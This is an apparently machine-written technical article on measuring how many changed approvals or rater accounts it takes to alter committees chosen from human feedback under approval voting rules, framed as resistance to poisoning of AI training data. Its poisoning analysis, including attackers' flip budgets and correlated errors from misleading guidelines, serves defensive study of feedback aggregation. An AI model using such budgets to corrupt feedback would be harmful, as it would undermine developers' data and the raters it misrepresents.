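# Flipped approvals and committee change as a measure of poisoning resistance in pluralistic preference aggregation

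## Approval ballots, committees and flipped votes

In an approval-based committee election, each voter marks every candidate they find acceptable, and a voting rule uses the marks to choose a committee of fixed size. Voting theorists measure the election's robustness by how many approvals someone would have to add, remove or move to change the winning committee. Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they collect judgments from many people and want to keep a small set of outputs that represents them. Someone may also poison the feedback data, which means deliberately corrupting it to change what a system selects or learns. The count of changed approvals could measure resistance to poisoning, but how well it does so depends on how closely the collection of feedback resembles an election.

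Suppose a developer shows 100 people five answers, *a* to *e*, that a language model wrote to the same question, and wants to keep three. Each person ticks every answer they would accept. Sixty-six people tick *a*, *b* and *c*, thirty-three tick only *d*, and one ticks only *e*. The numbers come from the textbook *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (Lackner and Skowron, 2022), which opens with a similar election.

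A rater is a person, or a model standing in for one, whose judgments the system aggregates. The candidates are the answers, and the approval profile is the full record of which raters approve which candidates. Here *n* is the number of raters, *k* is the size of the committee, Aᵢ is the set of candidates that rater *i* approves, and W is a possible committee. An approval ballot is quick to fill in, but it loses information. As Lackner and Skowron point out, a missing tick may mean indifference or opposition, and no rule that uses only the ticks can distinguish the two.

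### Three rules and their faster relatives

Approval Voting (AV) selects the *k* candidates with the most approvals. The Chamberlin–Courant rule (CC) maximises the number of raters who approve at least one committee member. Proportional Approval Voting (PAV) gives a rater's first approved member 1 point, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, and maximises the total. As formulas, with each sum running over all raters:

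- AV(W) = Σ |Aᵢ ∩ W|
- CC(W) = Σ min(1, |Aᵢ ∩ W|)
- PAV(W) = Σ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/|Aᵢ ∩ W|), where a rater with no approved member adds 0

All three rules belong to a family that the Danish astronomer Thorvald Thiele described in 1895. They differ only in how much a rater's second and later approved members count, and in the example this produces three different committees.

| Committee | AV score | CC score | PAV score |
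|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | **198** | 66 | 121 |
| *a*, *b*, *d* | 165 | 99 | **132** |
| *a*, *d*, *e* | 100 | **100** | 100 |

AV picks *a*, *b* and *c*, which leaves 34 people with no answer they approved. CC gives everyone an answer they approved, but one seat goes to an answer that only one person in a hundred approved. PAV gives two of the three seats to the two-thirds majority and the third to the supporters of *d*. Because the same people approve *a*, *b* and *c*, these answers are interchangeable, and CC and PAV each have three tied winning committees here (under PAV, for instance, *a*, *c* and *d* tie with *a*, *b* and *d*). Such a rule formally returns a set of winning committees, so a practical system needs a tie-breaker, such as alphabetical order, to choose one.

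Finding the best committee under CC or PAV is NP-hard, so no known algorithm is fast on every large profile. Greedy versions avoid this difficulty by filling the seats one at a time, always with the candidate that raises the score most. After each choice, GreedyCC in effect removes every rater who approves the chosen candidate, then picks the candidate with the most approvals among the remaining raters. GreedyPAV keeps those raters but reduces their weight to one half after their first approved candidate is chosen and to one third after their second.

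Phragmén's sequential rule gives every rater imaginary money at the same steady rate. As soon as the supporters of some candidate together hold one unit, they buy that candidate a seat and their balances return to zero. With alphabetical tie-breaking, GreedyCC selects *a*, *d* and *e* in the example, while GreedyPAV and Phragmén's rule both select *a*, *b* and *d*.

### Why a pluralistic system would avoid Approval Voting

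The best-known way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Raters see two responses to a prompt and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which scores a response to a prompt by predicting how desirable people would find it. They then train the language model further to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty that keeps it from moving too far from its starting point.

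A single number per response cannot represent lasting disagreement. The method treats raters who disagree as noisy observers of one shared truth, so when they hold different values, it settles the conflict in a way nobody chose. Halpern and colleagues present a theorem that the standard way of fitting the reward model, given unlimited comparisons and a fully flexible model, ranks responses by their Borda score. This is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn alternative. It tends to be higher for responses that almost everyone can tolerate than for responses that some raters love and others reject.

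Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems reflect the range of values people hold instead of one averaged judgment. In one approach, the developer chooses a committee of several outputs, or of several reward models that each capture a different strand of opinion, and wants the set as a whole to represent the raters. AV is poorly suited to this because a majority that approves the same *k* candidates takes every seat.

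Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014), in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting*, proposed a minimum standard that AV does not meet. A committee provides justified representation (JR) if, in every group of at least *n*/*k* raters who all approve a common candidate, at least one rater approves a committee member. The threshold is *n*/*k* because dividing *k* seats equally among *n* raters gives each block of that size a claim to one seat.

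In the example, *n*/*k* is 33⅓. The 33 supporters of *d* fall just short of that, so AV's committee passes even though it leaves a third of the raters unrepresented. If the one supporter of *e* had approved *d* instead, the group would number 34, and AV would still choose the same committee, which would then fail. Aziz and colleagues show that AV can fail in this way for every *k* of three or more. With *k* raters, for instance, one might approve a single candidate while the rest all approve the same *k* other candidates. Since *n*/*k* is then 1, the lone rater is a large enough group, but AV does not elect that rater's candidate.

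PAV always provides JR. Suppose at least *n*/*k* raters all approve some candidate *c* but approve no member of a PAV committee. Adding *c* would raise the score by at least *n*/*k*, since *c* would be the first approved member for each of them. If any other rater approves *j* members, removing any one of those members lowers that rater's contribution to the score by 1/*j*, so the rater's losses across the *j* members total 1. The losses summed over all raters and all *k* members are therefore at most *n* − *n*/*k*, so there is some member whose removal lowers the score by less than *n*/*k*. Replacing that member with *c* would raise the score, which is impossible because a PAV committee already has the highest score.

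CC, GreedyCC and Phragmén's rule also provide JR in every profile. GreedyPAV does so for committees of up to five members, but Aziz and colleagues note that it can fail for larger ones. A developer who adopts GreedyPAV for speed may therefore lose the guarantee that made PAV attractive.

The choice between CC and PAV depends on how many seats a large group should receive. Suppose there are three seats, and 98 raters approve both *a* and *b*, one approves only *c*, and one approves only *d*. CC elects *c*, *d* and just one of *a* and *b*, while PAV elects both *a* and *b*. PAV satisfies a stronger condition, extended justified representation, which requires that if at least ℓ·*n*/*k* raters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one of those raters has at least ℓ approved candidates on the committee.

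### Counting changes to the ballots

The three elementary changes to a profile are adding an approval to a ballot, removing one, and swapping, which moves an approval from one candidate to another on the same ballot. A flip is one addition or one removal, so a swap is two flips. In *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026) treat adding, removing and swapping as separate problems. They credit the version that mixes additions and removals to work by Boehmer and colleagues on participatory budgeting, where residents vote on which projects a city should fund.

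These operations underlie two measures with similar names. The robustness level describes a rule, and is the largest number of committee members that a single change can replace in any profile. More exactly, a rule's level for a given operation is the smallest ℓ such that, for every profile and every single use of that operation, each committee that won before differs in at most ℓ members from some committee that wins afterwards. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that the level is 1 for AV and *k* for CC, PAV, their greedy versions and Phragmén's rule. A level of *k* means that there is a profile in which changing one approval replaces the whole committee. The level does not measure how common such profiles are.

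The robustness radius of a profile under a given rule is the smallest number of changes that alters the set of winning committees. For AV in the example, *a*, *b* and *c* have 66 approvals each and *d* has 33. A flip can close the gap between *d* and the weakest winner by at most one, so the radius is 33 flips. A swap from *a* to *d* closes the gap between them by two, so 17 swaps are enough.

A related quantity, the rater radius, is the smallest number of raters whose ballots must change, in any way, to alter the result. Here it is also 17, because a rater who drops *a* and ticks *d* makes two useful flips. An attacker who controls 17 of the right accounts can therefore make the 33 flips needed to change the result, so anyone quoting a radius has to say whether it counts flips or raters.

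Because the definition compares sets of winning committees, a new tie counts as a change. After 33 additions, *d* ties with the other three answers, and AV has four winning committees instead of one. A system that breaks ties alphabetically would still output *a*, *b* and *c* until a thirty-fourth flip put *d* on the committee.

The convention has odder effects when the original winners are already tied. Suppose the lone supporter of *e* also approves *a*. Under PAV, this flip removes the committee {*b*, *c*, *d*} from the tied winners, so the radius is 1, but alphabetical tie-breaking selects *a*, *b* and *d* both before and after. Under CC the radius is also 1, but the output changes because *a* and *d* now cover all 100 raters, which leaves the third seat free, and alphabetical order gives it to *b* instead of *e*. A radius of 1 can therefore mean either that a committee member is replaced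 or that the set of tied committees changes in a way users would not notice.

### How the measure developed

The idea began with single-winner elections. *Computing the Margin of Victory for Various Voting Rules* (Xia, 2012) studied the margin of victory, which is the smallest number of voters who could change the winners by voting differently. Auditors need this number because, after an election with voting machines, they compare a random sample of electronic votes with the paper records, and a larger margin means they have fewer papers to check.

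For rules that always select one winner, deciding whether the margin is at most some number is the same problem as destructive bribery, in which a briber with a limited budget tries to stop the current winner from winning. Xia remarks that auditors and bribers have opposed motives, so a computation that is too hard for bribers is also too hard for auditors. The second difference Xia notes, which matters for poisoning, is that an auditor has the complete electronic votes, while a briber usually has only partial information about how people voted.

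The margin of victory counts the ballots changed, regardless of how much each one changes. In *On Elections with Robust Winners*, Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind instead counted swaps of neighbouring candidates on ranked ballots, which they treated as voter errors. They defined the robustness radius as the largest number of swaps that leaves the outcome unchanged, whereas the measure used today is the smallest number that can change it, which is one higher. Bredereck and colleagues extended this approach to committees elected with ranked ballots in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* (2017). They defined a rule's robustness level as the largest number of committee members that one swap can replace, and found that for typical rules it is either one or the entire committee.

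Gawron and Faliszewski (2019), in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, adapted both measures to approval ballots. Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2022), in *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules*, added the greedy rules, Phragmén's rule and simulations with random noise. The January 2026 paper merges these two studies under the first one's title, adds missing proofs and leaves out the experiments.

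Its stated motive is that voters make mistakes, officials and their machines record votes wrongly, and an organiser would like to know how such errors can change the result. In the 2022 paper, Faliszewski and colleagues also observe that computing the radius for many elections would measure a rule's robustness to targeted attacks in each one. They did not do this because the computation is NP-complete for the rules they were studying.

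Research on bribery in committee elections gives the attacker a specific goal. *On the Complexity of Destructive Bribery in Approval-Based Multi-winner Voting* (Yang, 2020) analyses problems in which the attacker wants to keep a list of named candidates out of every winning committee. Yang considers changes to single approvals and to whole ballots, and in some versions limits how far each bribed ballot may move from the original, because voters may not want to stray far from their true preferences. The robustness radius is the smallest number of flips that changes the winners in any way, so an attacker who flips approvals to keep a particular answer out, or to force one in, needs at least that many flips and may need far more.

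### From counting errors to resisting poisoning

The radius is defined for a fixed list of raters, so it gives a defender a lower bound on an attacker's effort only if poisoning consists of flipping approvals in a finished profile. An attacker who can register new accounts doesn't need to change anyone's ballot. Each new account also raises *n*, and with it the size a group must reach before JR protects it.

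The candidates in an election are also fixed before voting starts, but a language model can produce any number of answers, and a person or process chooses which ones the raters see. The raters' ballots are often incomplete. Halpern and colleagues stress that feedback covers a sparse set of comparisons from a small group of people, and that a learned preference model has to extend it to unseen responses, unseen prompts and a wider population. If a system predicts missing approvals, an attacker may be able to change many entries of the profile by corrupting the few judgments on which the predictions are based.

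The most doubtful assumption is that the attacker can choose flips freely. The radius counts every flip equally and is calculated as if the attacker could make the most damaging flips wherever they occur. An attacker who controls a handful of accounts cannot do that, and one who cannot see the other ballots may waste effort on flips that achieve nothing, so the radius overstates the danger from such attackers. It can also badly understate the danger, because raters who read the same misleading instruction or believe the same false claim may make correlated errors, which are wrong or changed judgments that tend to occur together because they share a cause. In the example above, one sentence in the guidelines that persuaded half of the majority to reject *a* would remove 33 approvals at once, which is AV's entire radius, without the attacker changing any ballots directly.

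## Proofs of how much one approval can change

A rule's robustness level depends on the worst possible profile for it. Besides the six rules introduced earlier, Faliszewski and colleagues work out the level of Satisfaction Approval Voting (SAV). Under SAV, each rater divides one point equally among the candidates they approve, and the *k* candidates with the most points win. A rater who approves four candidates gives each a quarter of a point.

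| Rule | Adding an approval | Removing an approval | Swapping an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AV | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| SAV | *k* | *k* | 1 |
| CC and PAV | *k* | *k* | *k* |
| GreedyCC, GreedyPAV and Phragmén's rule | *k* | *k* | *k* |

Terminology varies here. Lackner and Skowron use the name "robustness radius" for what the table lists, which is the level.

### Rules that score each candidate separately

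For AV, suppose a rater adds an approval for candidate *c*. Only *c*'s total changes, so if *c* already has a seat, the committee still wins. If *c* has no seat, *c* can at most overtake the weakest member, and then swapping the two gives a winning committee. If a rater instead removes an approval from a member, that member may fall below the best outsider, and swapping those two again gives a winning committee.

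A swap from *c* to *d* changes only the totals of *c* and *d*. Every member except perhaps *c* therefore still has at least as many approvals as every outsider except perhaps *d*. It is enough to compare the member with the fewest approvals to the outsider with the most, and exchange them if the outsider has more.

The bound adds up, so after *t* flips some winning AV committee differs from the original in at most *t* members. An attacker who wants to replace ten members therefore needs at least ten flips, and usually many more, because each newcomer must also close the gap in approvals with the member it replaces.

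SAV also scores each candidate separately, yet its level for additions is *k*. Suppose there are three seats, one rater approves *a*₁, *a*₂ and *a*₃, and another approves *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃. Each candidate has 1/3 of a point, so the three *a*'s are one of the tied winning committees. If the first rater also approves *b*₁, that rater's point splits four ways. The *a*'s fall to 1/4 each, *b*₁ rises to 7/12, and *b*₂ and *b*₃ stay at 1/3, so the three *b*'s become the only winning committee.

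Removing a tick has the opposite effect, because the rater's remaining ticks count for more. Suppose there are two seats, and one rater approves *s*, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Two other raters each approve *b* and five candidates whom nobody else supports. Then *s*, *a*₁, *a*₂ and *b* each have 1/3 of a point, so *b* and *s* are one of the winning pairs. If the first rater removes the tick for *s*, *a*₁ and *a*₂ rise to 1/2 each and take both seats.

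Under SAV, swapping one approved candidate for another leaves the number of approvals on the ballot unchanged. Only those two candidates' scores change, so the argument for AV applies and the swap replaces at most one committee member. Adding or removing an approval on its own can replace the entire committee. SAV therefore limits the damage from a rater who moves an approval to another candidate, but not from one who only adds an approval.

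### Nine raters and one added approval

Under CC and PAV, the score a candidate adds depends on who else is on the committee. Faliszewski and colleagues use this in a profile with three seats and six candidates, *a*₁ to *a*₃ (committee A) and *b*₁ to *b*₃ (committee B). Nine raters each approve exactly one *a* and one *b*, with every pairing used once. A tenth rater approves no one.

The nine raters can be arranged in a three-by-three grid, where each row contains the supporters of one *a* and each column contains the supporters of one *b*. The three rows together cover every rater exactly once, and so do the three columns. Every row shares a rater with every column, so a committee with both *a*s and *b*s gives some raters two approved members and leaves others with none.

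Now the tenth rater ticks *a*₁.

| Committee | CC before | CC after | PAV before | PAV after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **9** | **10** | **9** | **10** |
| B | **9** | 9 | **9** | 9 |
| Any mixture that includes *a*₁ | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

Committee B is among the winners before the flip, and A is the only winner afterwards, so flipping one approval has replaced all three members. The same construction works for every *k*, with *k*² raters in the grid.

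The size of the discount for a rater's second approved member makes no difference. Before the flip, each candidate has three approvals, each worth at most one point, so no committee of three can score more than nine. After the flip, a committee with *a*₁ has ten approvals. Only A scores the full ten points, because in any mixture that includes *a*₁, at least one rater approves two members.

If a second approved member counted for 0.99 of a point, the mixtures with *a*₁ would score 9.98, A would still win alone, and the level would still be *k*. If it counted for a full point, the rule would be AV, every committee containing *a*₁ would score 10, and B would need only one replacement. Any discount, however small, raises the level from 1 to *k*, even though with the 0.99 weight, swapping one member of B for *a*₁ would produce a committee only 0.02 points short of the best.

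Changing the tenth rater's starting ballot gives examples of the other two operations, removing a tick and moving one. If the rater starts with ticks for both *a*₁ and *b*₁, A and B tie at 10 under CC and PAV, and removing the tick for *b*₁ makes A the only winner. If the rater starts with a tick for *b*₁ alone, B wins by 10 to 9, and moving that tick to *a*₁ makes A win by 10 to 9.

The grid also works for the greedy rules if the tie-breaker favours the *b*'s. Before the flip, all six candidates have three approvals, so *b*₁ takes the first seat. Each *a* shares one supporter with *b*₁ and loses some or all of that supporter's weight, while *b*₂ and *b*₃ lose nothing and take the remaining seats. After the flip, *a*₁ has four approvals and takes the first seat, and the *b*'s now lose support.

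Phragmén's rule gives the same result because the four supporters of *a*₁ can afford their candidate at time 1/4. This purchase uses up the money of one supporter of each *b*, so at time 1/3 only *a*₂ and *a*₃ have supporters with enough money to buy them. In their 2022 paper, Faliszewski and colleagues had already proved level *k* for these three rules with a larger profile. They added that the result does not depend on a fixed tie-breaking order. For GreedyCC, for example, it also holds if the rule returns every committee that some tie-breaking would produce.

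### How close the contest has to be

The added approval has such a large effect because A and B were tied as winning committees beforehand. A system whose tie-breaker preferred A would have output A before and after the flip. The level is *k* because its definition requires every earlier winner, including B, to have a similar committee among the later winners.

The swap version needs no tie, but B leads by only one point. Under CC or PAV, one flip can reduce a committee's lead over a rival by at most one point. A single flip can therefore replace the whole committee only if a rival that shares no members with the winner is within one point of it. Checking for such a rival is hard in large profiles, as is finding the radius.

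Exact ties are common in small elections. *Ties in Multiwinner Approval Voting* (Janeczko and Faliszewski, 2023) generated 1,000 elections for each number of voters from 20 to 100, with 30 candidates and five seats. Some came from random models and others from ballots cast in participatory budgeting votes in Warsaw. The chance of a tie ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%, depending on the rule and the setting. CC generally produced the most ties and SAV the fewest, with AV often second.

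These figures count every tie, including ties between committees that differ in only one seat, so they don't measure how often a single flip could replace the whole committee. If a language model writes two paraphrases of one answer and the same raters approve both, a committee with one paraphrase may tie with a committee that has the other. A flip can then swap the paraphrases without changing any other seat. The nine-rater grid depends on a more unusual tie, in which two committees with no members in common are both optimal and every mixture of them is worse.

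### A different committee can serve raters equally well

In the grid, A and B each give all nine raters exactly one approved member. Replacing B with A leaves these raters no worse off, and the tenth rater gains. This is still the worst possible outcome under the level, which measures how much the committee changes and not how well the new members represent people. AV has the best possible level, yet its committee can leave a third of the raters with no approved answer both before and after a flip.

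For PAV, the damage to representation itself can be bounded, using a standard called EJR+, a slightly stronger form of extended justified representation. Whenever at least ℓ·*n*/*k* raters all approve some candidate left off the committee, EJR+ requires at least one of them to approve ℓ or more members. *Finding Representative and Approximately Efficient Committees* (2026) proves that a committee meets this standard if replacing any one member with any outside candidate would raise its PAV score by less than *n*/*k*².

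With 1,000 raters and five seats, *n*/*k*² is 40. No replacement improves the committee that PAV selects, and one flip changes the gain from any replacement by at most one point. The original committee therefore still satisfies EJR+ after any 39 flips, even if the first flip made PAV select five other candidates.

The reasoning also works in reverse, which makes it useful against poisoning. If a developer sees only corrupted ballots, and no more than 39 flips separate them from the honest ballots, the committee PAV selects from the corrupted ballots also satisfies EJR+ for the honest ones. However, the number of flips allowed shrinks with the square of the committee size. With 20 seats and the same 1,000 raters, it is only two.

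Kehne, Schmidt-Kraepelin and Sornat (2025), in *Robust Committee Voting, or The Other Side of Representation*, use this slack to keep committees stable over time. In their setting, raters rewrite their ballots one after another, and the system keeps its PAV committee until that committee fails EJR+. Causing a failure takes at least on the order of *n*/(*k*² log *k*) rewritten ballots. They also design randomised rules that avoid the abrupt jump from one committee to another.

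The margin of *n*/*k*² points is much stricter than requiring a score reasonably close to the best. *Reconfiguring Proportional Committees* (Dong, Frank and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which raters split into two equal halves, each approving its own *k* candidates. Giving every seat to one half's candidates achieves at least half of the best possible PAV score, although the other half of the raters get nothing.

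Requiring representation sometimes forces a large change in the committee. For every *k* of three or more, Dong and colleagues construct a profile with an isolated JR committee, meaning that every other JR committee differs from it in at least *k* − 1 members. With three seats, the profile has 27 raters, so JR protects only groups of at least nine. The isolated committee serves only nine raters, but every protected group that approves some other candidate includes one of them. If one more unserved rater approves such a candidate, it has nine unserved supporters, so the committee fails JR and at least two of its three members must be replaced.

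Neither CC nor PAV would choose a committee that serves nine of 27 raters. A system that accepts any committee passing a JR check might choose it, and would then be exposed to this kind of collapse. Dong and colleagues also prove that, for any profile, one can move between the committees that PAV and Phragmén's rule select by replacing one member at a time, without violating JR along the way. A developer could use such a path to introduce a new set of outputs gradually.

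Equal representation does little to protect against an attacker who wants one particular output on the committee. If *a*₁ contains a harmful error that its supporters overlooked, the move from B to A is a successful attack, even though every rater has an approved answer. Who is elected also matters when candidates have something at stake. Kehne and colleagues mention blockchain systems that elect a committee of validators and pay them for serving.

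### Why hard rules tend to have level *k*

A link between robustness and computation partly explains why level *k* is so common among proportional rules. Bredereck and colleagues prove in *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* that one can find a winning committee quickly if the rule selects the highest-scoring committees, the score of a given committee is easy to compute, and a constant bounds the rule's level. They also assume that for every number of voters and candidates there is some election with an obvious winner, which holds for all ordinary rules. Their theorem concerns ranked ballots, but Faliszewski and colleagues note that it carries over to approvals.

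The proof is an algorithm. For approval ballots and a rule with level 1, it works as follows:

1. Start with an artificial profile in which every rater approves the same *k* candidates, who obviously win.
2. Change this profile into the real one, one flip at a time.
3. After each flip, compute the score of the current committee and of every committee that differs from it in one member, and keep the best. Level 1 guarantees that at least one of these committees wins.

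After the last flip, the algorithm holds a winning committee for the real ballots. With 100 raters, 100 candidates and ten seats, it needs at most 10,000 flips and scores 901 committees after each. That is about nine million scorings, compared with 17 trillion possible committees. At a higher constant level, the algorithm checks more committees at each step, but the number remains manageable.

It is easy to compute a given committee's score under CC and PAV. So if one changed approval could replace only a bounded number of members under either rule, the algorithm would solve an NP-hard problem quickly, which almost all computer scientists believe is impossible. The number of members that one change can replace therefore probably grows with committee size.

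The theorem doesn't show that the level is exactly *k*, so the nine-rater grid is needed for that. Bredereck and colleagues construct rules with levels in between. One fills half the seats by a simple points system and the other half by a version of CC, and its level is roughly *k*/2. They found no established rule with an in-between level. The converse of the theorem is false, since SAV, the greedy rules and Phragmén's rule are all easy to compute and still have level *k*.

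On ranked ballots, the smallest change is a swap of two neighbouring candidates. The level is 1 for rules that score each candidate separately, such as *k*-Borda, which gives candidates points for their position on each ballot. A swap changes at most two candidates' scores, so the argument for AV applies again. The level is *k* for the single transferable vote, a proportional system used in some public elections, and for the ranked version of CC, which scores a committee by how highly each voter ranks their favourite member.

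The example for ranked CC involves no ties. With three seats, it has five voters, whose top two choices are:

- *x*, then *y*
- *a*₁, then *x*
- *a*₂, then *x*
- *b*₁, then *y*
- *b*₂, then *y*

The only winning committee is *x*, *b*₁ and *b*₂, which gives three voters their first choice and the two supporters of the *a*'s their second. If the first voter swaps *x* and *y*, the only winning committee becomes *y*, *a*₁ and *a*₂. The total score stays the same, but this time the change affects individual voters. The two who preferred the *a*'s now get their first choice, and the two who preferred the *b*'s drop to their second because someone else changed their ballot.

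## Calculating the smallest number of flips for one set of ballots

A level of *k* means that fragile profiles exist, but a developer also needs to know whether the ballots just collected form one of them. The robustness radius measures this as the smallest number of flips that would change the committee chosen from those ballots. Under AV, a developer can read the radius from a sorted list of approval totals, but it is much harder to find under the proportional rules because a close rival could be any of billions of possible committees.

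### The calculation for Approval Voting

Sort the candidates by their number of approvals, and let *s*ₖ and *s*ₖ₊₁ be the totals in positions *k* and *k* + 1. Faliszewski and colleagues prove that comparing these totals is nearly all the work:

- If *s*ₖ is larger, there is one winning committee and the radius is *s*ₖ − *s*ₖ₊₁. The cheapest change gives the strongest outsider that many extra approvals, or takes them from the weakest member. Swaps do both at once, so half as many are enough, rounded up.
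- If the totals are equal, the last seat is tied. One extra approval for either candidate changes the set of winning committees, unless every rater already approves both.
- If every rater does approve both, additions can change the result only by lifting another candidate to *n* approvals. The cheapest choice is the one with the highest total below *n*.

Removals work the same way in reverse, and the awkward case is when the tied candidates have no approvals. If both additions and removals are allowed, a tie for the last seat always has a radius of one, because any existing approval can be removed.

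The radius is also quick to calculate under SAV, even though one addition can replace the whole committee. For additions, the algorithm takes each pair of a member and an outsider and calculates how much each rater's tick for the outsider would narrow the gap between their scores. It then adds the most effective ticks first.

### One profile under three rules

Suppose 12 raters choose two answers. Seven approve *a* and *b*, one approves only *a*, and four approve only *c*.

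| Committee | AV score | CC score | PAV score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | **15** | 8 | 11.5 |
| *a*, *c* | 12 | **12** | **12** |
| *b*, *c* | 11 | 11 | 11 |

AV elects *a* and *b*. The weaker of them has seven approvals and *c* has four, so three flips make a tie.

CC elects *a* and *c*. If the rater who approves only *a* also approves *b*, the committee of *b* and *c* ties with the winner, so the radius is 1. The tie hardly matters to the raters, since *a* and *b* now have the same eight supporters and *c* is on both winning committees. Threatening *c*'s seat takes four flips, because the committee of *a* and *b* trails by four points. One way is for all four supporters of *c* to approve *a* as well.

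PAV also elects *a* and *c*, but by only half a point. If one supporter of *c* also approves *b*, the score of the committee of *a* and *b* rises to 12.5, and that committee wins outright. The other three supporters of *c*, a quarter of the panel, then have no approved answer on the committee. JR doesn't prevent this, because with 12 raters and two seats it protects only groups of at least six.

CC and PAV both have a radius of 1, but the flip under CC swaps one answer for another with the same supporters, while the flip under PAV leaves a minority unrepresented. AV has the largest radius, but its committee did not represent that minority even before any flips. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to ask a narrower question, such as how many flips it takes to remove *c* from every winning committee. It takes five under CC, where four only produce a tie, and one under PAV.

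### A lower bound from the runner-up

Under AV, CC and PAV, one flip can reduce a committee's lead over a rival by at most one point, because an approval adds between zero and one point to any committee's score. If the winner leads every other committee by *g* points, fewer than *g* flips cannot even produce a tie, so the radius is at least *g*, rounded up.

This bound is exact when CC has a single winning committee. A committee covers a rater if it includes someone that rater approves. Suppose the winner covers *g* more raters than the runner-up, so the runner-up leaves at least *g* raters uncovered. If *g* of those raters add an approval for the same runner-up member, one who is not on the winning committee, the runner-up gains *g* points and the winner gains none, so they tie. The bound is also exact for AV, where the runner-up is the winning committee with its weakest member replaced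 by the strongest outsider.

Under PAV the true radius can be larger than the lead. Suppose 20 raters all approve *a*, 12 of them also approve *b*, and four of the other eight also approve *c*. With two seats, *a* and *b* beat *a* and *c* by 26 points to 22. The lead is four points, but every rater already has *a* on the committee, so each added approval of *c* is worth only half a point and a tie takes eight flips.

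A developer can use the bound without finding the runner-up by showing that no other committee scores above some ceiling. The winner's score minus that ceiling is then a safe value for *g*. Integer programming software, which optimises a score over yes-or-no choices, produces such ceilings as it searches.

GreedyCC and GreedyPAV fill one seat at a time, so a similar argument applies to each round. A round's lead is the chosen candidate's score minus the runner-up's. As long as the earlier choices stay the same, a flip changes the difference between two candidates' scores by at most one point. If there are fewer flips than the smallest lead, every round has the same outcome. The smallest lead is therefore an easily computed lower bound on the number of flips needed to change the committee. The true minimum may be higher, because a flip that changes the order in which candidates win seats may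 leave the final committee the same.

### Why the exact radius is hard to find

Faliszewski and colleagues prove that finding the radius is NP-hard under CC and PAV, whether the changes are additions, removals or swaps. Even deciding whether one change is enough is NP-hard. Their proof turns a known hard problem, exact cover by three-sets, into an election. In that problem, the task is to choose triples from a given list so that every item in a given set appears exactly once.

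Take the items 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {4, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 4}. The first and third triples solve the puzzle. To build the election for CC with two seats, make each triple a candidate and add two default candidates. The raters are as follows:

1. Six raters represent the items. Each approves the triples that contain their item and one of the default candidates, who get three of these raters each.
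2. For each pairing of a triple with a default candidate, three raters approve both. These 24 raters penalise any committee that mixes the two types.
3. Another 24 raters each approve one triple, six per triple, which brings the triples' totals level with those of the default candidates.
4. One last rater approves only the first default candidate.

The two default candidates score 31 and win. The committee that solves the puzzle scores 30, and every other committee scores at most 29. Removing the last rater's tick creates a tie, so the radius is 1. If no pair of triples solved the puzzle, every rival would be at least two points behind, and one flip would not be enough. A fast method that always correctly decides whether the radius is 1 could therefore be used to solve every such puzzle quickly.

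Under CC and PAV, the difficulty lies in finding a close rival. The greedy rules and Phragmén's rule are easy to run, so the difficulty has to come from choosing the flips. The proof for GreedyCC uses a puzzle with 3*n* items and 3*n* triples, where *n* is not the number of raters. Every triple eventually wins a seat, and one more seat goes to either *p* or *d*. Candidate *d* has extra supporters attached to each item, who stop counting once a triple containing that item has won a seat. So *p* beats *d* only if the first *n* triples chosen cover every item. An attacker with *n* additions can use *n* blank ballots to make any *n* triples win seats first, but finding the right triples requires solving the puzzle.

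For these sequential rules the problem is NP-complete, which means it is NP-hard but anyone can check a proposed answer quickly by running the rule before and after the flips and comparing the committees. Faliszewski and colleagues point out that even this check seems to be intractable under CC and PAV.

### Panels small enough for an exact answer

None of this prevents an exact calculation when there are few candidates. With 15 answers and four seats there are only 1,365 committees, so a computer can score them all. If one committee wins outright, the radius under CC or PAV follows in three steps:

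1. For each rival committee and each rater, find how far one flip on that rater's ballot could narrow the winner's lead, then two flips, and so on.
2. Combine these figures across raters to find the fewest flips that close the lead.
3. Take the smallest result over all rivals.

The calculation is hard because there are so many possible committees, about 848 million with 40 answers and ten seats. Adding raters makes it only slightly harder, because each rater's contribution to the lead depends only on that rater's own ballot.

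A small panel of raters also makes the calculation easier, because two answers approved by exactly the same people are interchangeable. With five raters, there are at most 32 kinds of answer, however many answers a language model writes. Faliszewski and colleagues mention algorithms for CC and PAV whose running time grows steeply only with the number of candidates, and others whose running time grows steeply only with the number of raters. *Robustness Among Multiwinner Voting Rules* gives comparable algorithms for ranked ballots, with the example of an agency that asks a few experts to rank research proposals. If a small number of changes would alter the result, the agency could invite more experts before deciding.

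A developer who only wants to test particular flips can rerun the rule after each one. The Python library abcvoting, which accompanies Lackner and Skowron's textbook, computes the winning committees for the rules discussed here.

### Counting raters instead of flips

Someone who controls an account can make several flips on one ballot, so when AV has a single winning committee, the rater radius is half the gap in approvals between its weakest member and the strongest outsider, rounded up. In the profile with 12 raters, if two raters who approve *a* and *b* switched to *a* and *c*, *c* would take *b*'s seat.

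Under CC, a rater contributes one point or nothing to each committee, so rewriting a ballot can shift the difference between two committees by at most two points. Under PAV the shift can be larger. A rater who approves the whole winning committee and nobody on a rival contributes 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k* points to the winner's lead. If the rater reverses the ballot, the same amount counts against the winner. The total shift is

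2(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*k*),

which is about 4.6 points for five seats and 5.9 for ten.

Suppose a PAV committee of five leads every rival by 40 points. Changing the result takes at least 40 flips, but the lower bound on raters is only nine, since nine raters could shift the difference by up to 41 points. Whether nine are enough depends on their original ballots. The full shift is possible only against a rival that shares no members with the winner. If the rival replaces just *j* members, the harmonic sum that limits each rater's shift stops at 1/*j*. Against a rival with one new member, each rater can therefore shift the difference by at most two points, and the bound rises to 20 raters.

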